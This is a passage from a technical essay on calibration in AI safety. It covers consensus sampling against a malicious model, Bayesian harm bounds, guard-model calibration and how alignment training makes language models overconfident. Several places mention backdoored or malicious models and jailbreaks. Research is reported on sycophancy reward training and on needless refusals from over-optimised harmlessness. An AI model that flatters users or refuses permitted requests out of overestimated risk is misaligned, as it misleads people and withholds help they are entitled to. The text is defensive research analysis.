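|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.55 | 0.6875 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |

The software picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give that answer, divided by the average of all three. The first answer passes 92% of the time and the third 30%. The overall chance of acceptance is Z = 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.8, and dividing each term by Z gives the last column. The software abstains if R rounds all fail, which has a probability of 0.2ᴿ, or 20% for one round and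 4% for two.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Suppose the third answer is unsafe. The models' risks are then 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The two lowest average 0.05, so the bound for one round is 5%. The actual risk is also 5%, because the system answers 80% of the time and gives the third answer in 6.25% of those cases. Adding rounds reduces abstentions but weakens the bound.

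The method limits the influence of an attacker who controls one model. If model 3 always gave the third answer, that answer's share would rise only to 10%, compared with 37% if the operator averaged the models. However, the chance of abstaining in the first round would rise from 20% to 50%.

The method's drawback is that it discounts minority predictions by design. In the example, the third answer falls from an average of 16.7% to 6.25%. If the average was calibrated, the system understates the third answer's probability by more than half and overstates the first's by about 9 percentage points. The error is larger if model 3 differs from the others because it is more accurate, since its estimate of 40% also becomes 6.25%.

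Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became a US standard. It seemed the best-designed option, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor.

The bigger problem for long replies is abstention. Two honest models can agree on the facts but assign very different probabilities to any particular wording, which the method treats as disagreement and may abstain. Kalai and colleagues call this lack of overlap a crucial limitation. The assumption that s models are safe can also fail, because some jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) work on many models.

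*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining so often and proposes a version that never does. After R failed rounds, it returns one of the answers it rejected. With R = 1 in the example, it returns whatever it drew, so the third answer goes back to 16.7%, its probability under a simple average of the models. With R = 2, the third answer gets 8.1%. This version is less safe than one that abstains if the third answer is unsafe, but it is better calibrated if the average was calibrated.

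### A cautious estimate of harm

When an AI system takes an action, such as running a command on a server, the risk depends on how the world works as well as on what the system outputs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability of harm when several theories of the world fit the evidence.

Suppose there are two theories about a proposed action. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.9, and under it the chance of harm is 0.01. Theory B has a posterior probability of 0.1, and under it the chance of harm is 0.4. The standard Bayesian estimate is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049.

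Bengio and colleagues instead look for a plausible theory that predicts high harm. In the simplest version, they pick the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm. The product is 0.009 for A and 0.04 for B, so they pick B, which gives a bound of 0.4.

They prove that with enough data, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The argument has two steps:

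1. As independent observations accumulate, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one.
2. After that, a false theory can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

However, the proof doesn't say how much data is enough, and real observations are rarely independent.

A second version drops the assumption of independence. The software ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes that theory's own posterior. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. Theory B's posterior is 0.1 and the running total is 1, so the software keeps B if α is 0.1 or less, and the bound is again 0.4. If α is 0.2, it keeps only A, and the bound is 0.01, which is lower than the average.

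The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. For example, if the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and the operator wants 95% certainty, α has to be below 0.00005. The software then has to include very improbable theories when it calculates the bound, and one theory that predicts a high risk of harm is enough to raise it.

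Such a bound is designed to overestimate the probability of harm. If the posteriors are calibrated, then of every 1,000 actions with these numbers, theory A is true for 900 and theory B for 100. About 49 of the 1,000 actions cause harm, 9 where A is true and 40 where B is true. Assigning all 1,000 a 40% chance of harm would therefore give a calibration error of about 0.35. But 40% is correct for the 100 actions where B is true, and the average of 4.9% is about eight times too low for them.

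### Acting on the bound and reporting the average

One reply is that the system can block the action because the bound is 40% and still tell the user that its best estimate is 4.9%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar separation. Its "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability of harm from a proposed action, and whether the action goes ahead would then depend on how much risk people will tolerate.

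The reply is right that caution doesn't require dishonesty, but the argument holds only if the system reports the average. A user who learns only that the system blocked the action may well assume the risk is far above 4.9%.

The bound may not be necessary, since an operator can be cautious by using the average with a strict cut-off. If harm would be 30 times as bad as success would be good, the action is worth taking only when the chance of harm is below 1/31, or 3.2%. An operator using that cut-off would block an action with an average of 4.9%.

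The two approaches differ when theories disagree. Suppose both theories put the chance of harm from a second action at 4.9%. The average is then the same for both actions, but the bound is 4.9% for the second and 40% for the first. The bound is useful if nobody trusts the weights on the theories. If B's posterior should have been 0.3, the correct average for the first action would be 12.7%, but the bound would still be 40%.

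The 2024 paper tests the bound in a simulated gambling game. The player chooses among ten options, each with a random set of features, and a hidden rule determines which features pay. Each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the best-paying options are also the most dangerous. The player has up to 25 turns and updates its beliefs about the hidden rule after each one.

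Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails over 10,000 games. Each one blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a cut-off.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Bound with a very small α | Blocked almost everything, with few explosions and little reward |
| Bound with a middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Bound with α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, with frequent explosions |
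| Average over theories | No explosions at strict cut-offs, frequent ones at loose cut-offs |

The bound therefore had no clear advantage over the average. But the game was close to ideal for the average, because the true rule was always among the candidates and the prior matched how the game chose it. Neither condition would hold in a real system, so its average would be less reliable.

Bengio and colleagues say that limiting excessive caution is still an open problem. Blocking actions makes excessive caution harder to fix, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, so nobody learns that the harm estimate was too high.

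### How well calibrated are guard models?

Most filters rely on a guard model's risk score rather than comparing theories of the world. Researchers can measure the score's calibration as they would for any other forecast.

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks, taking each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to words such as "safe" and "unsafe". The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11% to 29%. Several models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, gave more than 90% confidence to most of their verdicts.

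Accurate models were not always well calibrated. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models on seven datasets. The table shows nine of them, including the best and the worst. The last column is for harmless prompts that look harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito.

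| Guard model | Average ECE | ECE on harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 29.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% |

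LLaDA-Guard, the researchers' own model, hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The difference between the two gives the probability of harm. Most guard models instead read the text and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". Every word in the text contributes to LLaDA-Guard's score, so a single alarming phrase should have less influence.

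This may be why LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated, but the models also differ in their training data and architecture, so the comparison can't prove it. When Lek and colleagues made the same model predict the single word instead, it classified texts less accurately, but they didn't measure its calibration.

Newer guard models aren't always better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 has a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than Llama Guard 3 and makes some very confident mistakes. Its average log score, which penalizes such mistakes heavily, was 1.69 (lower is better). A model that always answered 50% would score 0.69.

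Both papers tested Llama Guard 3 on the same three sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues found an ECE of about 14% on each, while Lek and colleagues found 7% to 8%. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from how the researchers ran the tests, and it isn't evidence that calibration has improved since 2024.

The prompt also affects how some guard models classify the reply. Lek and colleagues paired each safe reply with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard classified the replies as unsafe 42 percentage points more often. The rise was 31 points for WildGuard, 6 for LLaDA-Guard, and close to zero for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. A guard model with this fault could block a correct and harmless answer because the question sounded dangerous.

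### How a guard model's mistakes change the answers

A guard model's mistakes can distort the answers even when nothing harmful is involved. Suppose a gardener asks whether a spray will kill aphids. The model replies "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and it is calibrated. The guard model wrongly flags 40% of the "yes" replies, because they describe killing, but only 5% of the "no" replies. If the system redraws the flagged replies, the share of "yes" becomes

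0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.60

If the guard model wrongly flagged 40% of both kinds of reply, the share of "yes" would stay at 70%, although the guard would make more mistakes. The damage therefore depends on whether the mistakes favour one answer over another, which the guard model's ECE doesn't measure. A tester could check this by comparing false-alarm rates for different answers to the same question.

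An operator who wants to block replies with at least a 20% chance of harm needs a score of 0.2 to mean 20%. If the model is overconfident and nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, moving the cut-off changes few decisions, and the operator can't pick out the doubtful cases for a person to review.

Certificates based on guard scores have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues tested their upper bounds with ShieldGemma 9B as the guard model. Its average ECE in the 2026 comparison was 11.9%, which is above the 10% maximum risk they chose. The datasets were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an error of that size could matter more than the statistical uncertainty the certificate covers.

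### Predicting harm from the first few words

Guard models usually learn from labels that say a text is either safe or unsafe. But the beginning of a reply could lead to either kind of ending. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, train a guard model to predict how likely each is:

1. A language model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. The software completes the reply 16 times from that point.
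3. A judge model labels each completed reply as safe or unsafe. If it labels 4 of the 16 unsafe, the target is 0.25.
4. ProbGuard learns to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities the language model gave to possible tokens at each step.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three language models and three sets of prompts, using the first ten tokens of each reply. ProbGuard's average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 13.1% for the best of 13 alternatives. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine settings and the lowest ECE in eight.

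The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on the quantity that the test measured, while most of the alternatives were trained to assess the text they were given. The Brier scores also compare each prediction with the estimated share of unsafe endings rather than with a single outcome. A perfect prediction of 0.5 scores 0 here but would score 0.25 in an ordinary test, so these scores look much better than ordinary Brier scores.

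A more basic problem is that "harmful" means whatever the judge model labels as harmful. Huang and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 replies, half of which the dataset labelled harmful. It agreed with the dataset on 94.3% of them, while GPT-5 agreed on 79.1%, mainly because GPT-5 flagged 41% of the replies labelled safe. Of all 1,000 replies, GPT-5 flagged about 70% and the researchers' judge about 50%. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the average outcome. On these replies, a guard model perfectly calibrated to one judge would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.2 when measured against the other.

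ProbGuard also cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak against one model, from 54% to 0.8% on one set of harmful requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. But both sets contained only harmful requests, so a guard model that blocked everything would have scored even better.

Filtering on a perfectly calibrated forecast of harm can still make the answers less calibrated. In the lock example, a perfectly calibrated ProbGuard would give a 90% risk after the word "likely", since 90% of those replies go on to give instructions, and 0% after "unlikely". If the operator stops every reply with a risk above 50% and draws again, the only verdict left is "unlikely", although a burglar could pick 80% of these locks. This is worse than the truncated distribution, in which 28.6% of replies still use "likely".

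## Why alignment training makes models overconfident, and by how much

Unlike a filter outside the model, alignment training changes the model's own probabilities, even for questions unrelated to harm. It usually makes the model more confident. Comparing what pre-training rewards with what later training rewards helps explain why.

Suppose a model meets 1,000 yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and "yes" is right for 600 of them. Let q be the probability it gives to "yes". Pre-training penalises the model by −log of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If that text is the right answer, the average penalty is

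−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. Now suppose a developer gives the model one point for each right answer instead. The average score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The best-scoring model always answers "yes". It is still right only 60% of the time, but its confidence is 100%. The grader made no mistakes, so the overconfidence comes entirely from the scoring rule.

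### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to raise its average score, or reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a model trained only for reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly.

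Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, p₀. The model p then maximises

average of r(y) − b × KL(p‖p₀)

where r(y) is the reward for reply y and b sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / C

where C scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The proof has three steps:

1. Take logarithms of the formula and rearrange it to get r(y) = b × log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + b × log C.
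2. Put this into the objective. The terms with p₀ cancel, leaving b × log C − b × KL(p‖p*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best choice.

A hard safety rule is the limit of this formula. Suppose allowed replies get a reward of 0 and forbidden ones get −R. Then C = Z + (1 − Z) × exp(−R/b), where Z is the safe mass. As R/b grows, the probability of forbidden replies approaches 0, C approaches Z, and p* for allowed replies approaches p₀(y)/Z, the truncated distribution. In the mushroom example, R/b = 2 leaves "edible" with a probability of 14%, the same as reweighting with λ = 2.

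Training a model to obey a strict rule can therefore distort its probabilities just as redrawing does. The distortion is harder to undo because the operator needs to count rejected drafts to estimate Z, and a trained model produces none.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the reward is evidence about the truth only to the extent that true replies score better, and even then it usually makes the update too strong or too weak. For a correct update, exp(r/b) would have to match how strongly the evidence favours each answer, and developers don't choose b to make it match.

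### How a 60% belief becomes a 92% one

When a model chooses between two answers, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(d/b), where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the original model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to the other, and the rewards differ by 1.

| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | If the reward favours the 60% answer | If it favours the 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
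| 2 | 1.65 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.997% | 99.993% |

At b = 0.5, the 60/40 belief becomes 92/8. If the original model was calibrated, the answer with 92% confidence is still right only 60% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.32. If the reward favours the other answer, perhaps because it sounds friendlier, the model is 83% confident in an answer that is right 40% of the time. At b = 0.1, the original belief has almost no effect.

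The penalty also doesn't prevent overconfidence with the honest grader from the first example. Across questions the model can't tell apart, "yes" earns 0.6 points on average and "no" earns 0.4. At b = 0.1, this difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.39, and the model again ends up 92% confident.

These figures describe the target of training, but real training usually stops well before reaching it. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in real training runs. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

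### Preference collapse

Much of the reward in alignment training comes from people choosing between two replies. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. The standard method turns this share into a difference in reward of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Let b be the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equal probability and b = 1, the trained model would choose A 70% of the time, matching the human share. At b = 0.1, it would choose A 99.98% of the time.

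Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this preference collapse. They define it as a model giving the preferred reply a larger share than the proportion of people who prefer it:

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) > share of people who prefer A

A value of 0.1 is realistic. According to *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the developers of Zephyr, an open model, used it for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method has the same optimum as the formula above but learns directly from the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. If the data contain only one person's choice for each pair, the optimum is even more extreme, because the training loss keeps falling as the model favours the chosen reply more strongly.

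If 70% of people like bullet points and the model always uses them, its replies become monotonous but no less accurate. This preference collapse becomes a calibration error if the model also starts to strongly favour one option on factual questions. Xiao and colleagues argue that this happens, and that aligned models settle on one option in a multiple-choice question whether or not it is right. They measured ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 in aligned models, but those figures alone can't show that preference collapse was the cause.

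### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

A more direct test of whether the habit spreads comes from He and colleagues. They separate two things a model is unsure about in a multiple-choice test, which option is right (answer uncertainty) and how to begin the reply (format uncertainty):

p(reply) = p(answer | format) × p(format)

Suppose a base model has a 0.3 probability of beginning its reply with a letter, and a 0.6 probability of choosing "B" when it does. The measured probability of "B" is then 0.18, so the model looks underconfident even if the 0.6 is well calibrated. He et al. saw this in base versions of Llama. With five worked examples in the prompt, the models learned to begin with a letter and became well calibrated.

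Ideally, alignment training would raise the 0.3 towards 1 and leave the 0.6 alone. To see what happens when training changes one or the other, He and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the toy task of choosing which of four options matched a word in the question. Some versions learned only the format, some only the choice of option, and some both. The researchers made each version once with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and once with DPO.

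They then tested all the versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The versions that had learned only the format stayed about as accurate and as well calibrated as the base model given worked examples. All the others became overconfident, especially the one that had learned to choose options through DPO.

The models learned nothing about law or biology from the toy task, so their extra confidence in those subjects must have spread from the training. This supports the claim about preference collapse, although the experiment used only one small model from 2023.

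It also suggests how safety training might do little damage to calibration. Refusing is partly a matter of format, since the model's choice whether to answer comes before its choice of answer. If safety training changed only the first choice, the model's confidence in the answers it still gives might stay calibrated. This is a hypothesis, because He et al. didn't train their models to refuse.

### How large is the effect?

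Xiao et al. credit OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report with first observing that alignment harms calibration. He et al. (2023) found that every aligned Llama model they tested had a higher ECE than its base model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) gives more recent figures for Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

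| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned | ECE, base → aligned | Implied average confidence when aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% → 14.2% | 0.07 → 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% → 29.8% | 0.02 → 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% → 39.8% | 0.02 → 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% → 47.8% | 0.04 → 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% → 28.1% | 0.06 → 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% → 32.8% | 0.04 → 0.47 | 80% |
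| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% → 43.1% | 0.06 → 0.45 | 88% |

Accuracy changed by three points at most, while the ECE rose at least fivefold in every model. The last column adds the aligned model's accuracy to its ECE, which gives its average confidence if it is overconfident at every confidence level. By this calculation, Gemma-3-12B is about 93% confident and 40% accurate. Its ECE of 0.53 is close to 0.60, the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy.

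The column also shows that the aligned Gemma models become more confident as they get larger, with implied confidence rising from 80% to 96%. Their ECE falls from 0.66 to 0.48 only because larger models are right more often, so the fall doesn't show that they are less affected.

Other tests gave similar results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that average confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% after alignment. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, alignment raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 54% to 63%, but its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.33.

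### Confident errors in short factual answers

Multiple-choice tests measure a model's confidence in a single letter, but people seldom ask for single-letter answers in practice. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write short answers to 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, which a reader or program relying on confidence would fail to check.

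| Model | Confident wrong answers, base → aligned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the first column, in which confident errors rise 10 to 35 times. But aligned models also gave many more correct confident answers, so the second column, calculated from the paper's counts, measures calibration more fairly. A calibrated model should get at most 5% of its answers at this confidence level wrong. All five base models met that standard, but none did after alignment, when their error rates were three to ten times higher.

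The size of the rise also depends on details of the test. In another comparison in the same paper, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 92 to 924, which is tenfold rather than 35-fold.

Asking again doesn't reliably expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that an aligned model had got confidently wrong, the model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. We should expect this if training has sharpened the distribution, since a wrong answer with a very high probability will keep coming up.

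The overconfidence appears in the models' last layers. Huang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the wrong answer had almost no lead over the next most likely answer until the last 15% of the layers, where its lead grew to more than 4 points on the model's internal scale. A 4-point lead means odds of about 55 to 1. Right answers pulled ahead at the same stage, so the timing did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

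### The chat format and the model's own answers

Aligned models normally run inside a chat template, which marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. The template might itself raise confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU to separate its effect from that of training. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the aligned models without the template and 0.22 with it. Training therefore caused about five-sixths of the rise. (They computed the ECE over all four options, so these figures aren't comparable with those for MMLU-Pro.)

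Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the rise in confident errors to training, but their counts don't clearly support this. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the added errors in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The template may matter more for written answers than for letters. Either way, comparing a base model with a chatbot measures the effects of training and the template together.

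Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question, placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers measured it from token probabilities, 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

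The models' confidence was also inconsistent. The four options exclude one another, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. On average, it added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared to be the user's, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

This bias changes how a model judges an existing answer, whereas the sharpening described above changes which answer the model gives and how probable that answer is. Comparing two models therefore also requires keeping the source of the answers the same.

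### Which stage of training does the damage?

If the argument about scoring rules is right, supervised fine-tuning should do less harm than reinforcement learning or DPO, because it uses the same penalty as pre-training. The evidence partly supports this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares these methods on one small Qwen model, using the same training data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. He and colleagues found that Zephyr's confidence stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO, but a second model's confidence rose during both stages.

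*The Alignment Tax* followed Zephyr through the same stages and measured how much its answers varied, using ten answers to each of 200 questions. All ten answers were alike on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The figure for an aligned Qwen model was 28.5%, so the training recipe or model size matters a great deal. The method grouped answers by shared words and sorted the base model's ten answers into 9.3 groups on average, so it may have measured differences in wording more than differences in belief.

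*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that outputs on open-ended requests were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, which suggested that the similarity might come from the base model. If so, some of the similarity that people attribute to preference training existed before it.

Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 confidence measures before and after fine-tuning and found that the results varied widely. Even one more pass through the data could noticeably weaken the link between a model's confidence and the quality of its output, and the best measure changed during training. A low training loss guarantees good calibration only on data like the training data.

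Some sharpening of a model's probabilities may be useful, but it can make the model overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, the average of −log p over text the model writes, with its log loss, the same average over text people wrote. The two should be equal. If people choose one phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that matches those rates has an entropy and a log loss of 0.67. A model sharpened to 92% and 8% has an entropy of 0.29 and a log loss of 1.05, so it is much less uncertain than its performance justifies.

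Cao and colleagues found that base models become too uncertain when they generate long texts. Small errors build up, entropy climbs above the log loss, and the text becomes incoherent. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and left the largest models with too little entropy. A base model can therefore be well calibrated on short questions but too uncertain in long passages, and training that corrects the uncertainty in long passages can worsen calibration on short questions.

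### A reward for agreeing with the user

If any reward for pleasing people makes models overconfident, a reward for flattery should do so clearly. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* by comparing three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training, the second was trained on 3,000 ordinary questions with correct answers, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning to flatter. The third version gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, lost a point for contradicting it, and gained up to half a point more for confident language.

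On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECEs were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103. Despite the paper's title, the difference between the first and third versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The 95% intervals extended about 0.02 to 0.03 either side of each figure, so the test could have missed a small effect, but not one close to the rises of 0.27 or more that Hu and colleagues measured.

The result was probably weak because the training was short, with a penalty of b = 0.1 for diverging from the original model, and because the model often resisted agreeing with wrong answers. Sahoo also calls the starting model a base model but attributes its resistance to instruction tuning. If it had already been through alignment, much of the calibration loss may have occurred before the experiment began. Even so, the result shows that a bad reward doesn't always produce a measurable loss of calibration.

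### Does the direction depend on the measurement?

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) found cases in which alignment seemed to improve calibration. They compared base and aligned models from six families on five sets of questions. Expected calibration error fell for OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on a test of common sense, and for Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

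Sharpening always raises a model's confidence in its favoured answer, but whether this improves or worsens calibration depends on where the model started. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 50% and is right 70% of the time. If training raises its confidence to 72% without changing its accuracy, the ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.02. He and colleagues showed that base models can start out underconfident when the prompt has no worked examples, and Oh and Hwang's prompts had none.

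The result also depends on the metric, because the usual ECE checks only the probability of the top answer. Suppose a model gives 70% to its first choice and is right 70% of the time, but gives the remaining 30% to its second choice, which is right only 10% of the time. Its ECE is 0, although the model is overconfident in its second choice. The static calibration error (SCE) checks the probability of every option and would detect this. Oh and Hwang found that in the cases where the ECE fell, the SCE rose or barely changed.

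Oh and Hwang also measured confidence in three ways. When they added up the scores of all the tokens in each option's text, the SCE rose consistently. When they used only the lowest-scoring token, it fell by 1% to 6% for two models on two tests. When they used the letter of each option, it rose for every model on every test. They consider the SCE with letters the strictest combination, because it covers all the options and avoids confusion between options with similar wording. They conclude that alignment harms calibration.

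Their reasons for preferring that combination are sound, but a strict measure may not be representative. Alignment training is also likely to affect option letters most, because it teaches the model to answer directly. The safest reading is that alignment consistently harms calibration when confidence comes from option letters, and usually harms it otherwise.

For models that reason before answering, it also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before it began to reason. After it finished reasoning, its confidence was more useful for picking out reliable answers than that of the other models compared. A single ECE for such a model would not show both results.

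Aligned models also differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked recent models to state their confidence on questions with four options. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, using the whole range and giving higher figures when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always chose either about 25%, the level for a pure guess, or between 80% and 100%. Both models had been aligned, so alignment doesn't inevitably cause severe overconfidence, at least in stated confidence.

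### How much of this is due to safety training?

None of the comparisons between base and aligned models isolates the effect of safety training. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean any alignment-related training, including training for instruction following, style and safety. Their Gemma result shows that something in Google's whole process raised the ECE from 0.02 to 0.53, but that increase can't be attributed to safety training alone.

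The formula for the KL penalty gives a reason to suspect that the overconfidence comes from parts of the training other than safety. Suppose a safety reward depends only on whether a reply is harmful. For a question about medieval history, every plausible answer is harmless and gets the same reward, so the factor exp(r/b) cancels out and the best distribution is the original one. MMLU-Pro consists almost entirely of such questions. At the optimum, a pure safety reward would leave a model's confidence on them unchanged, while rewards for correct or pleasing answers would increase it.

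But real training changes weights that all topics share, and the toy task showed that confidence can spread to unrelated subjects. Some model components contribute both to refusals and to false answers (see the section on refusals). Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this is why training on harmless data can weaken refusals, and the reverse effect is also plausible.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an early example of safety training going too far. Many of its models gave the same exaggerated reply to any question that was even remotely sensitive. The researchers attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. The formula predicts this collapse onto one safe reply when a single stock reply scores best. But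 this loss of variety on sensitive questions is only weak evidence about the models' confidence on other questions.

Safety training can also miscalibrate a model's estimate of how likely a request is to be harmful. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes needless refusals as the result of overestimating this probability. A model could make this mistake with requests that contain the word "kill" and still be perfectly calibrated on history questions.

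### An experiment that would isolate safety

To measure the effect of safety training, researchers would need to change only the safety data:

1. They start with one base model and train several copies on the same instructions and preferences, after removing any examples in which people chose a reply because it was safer.
2. Half of the copies also get safety data, such as harmful requests with refusals. The others get the same number of ordinary examples, so that every copy has the same amount of training.
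3. They write pairs of questions with known answers, one harmless and one sensitive, such as what gas forms when vinegar meets baking soda and what gas forms when bleach meets ammonia. They keep pairs that the base model finds equally difficult.
4. They measure confidence in the same way for every copy and require an answer to every question, so that refusals don't change which answers they score. They report how often each copy would have refused separately.

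The invented ECEs below show how to read the results.

| | Harmless questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Trained without safety data | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trained with safety data | 0.21 | 0.33 |

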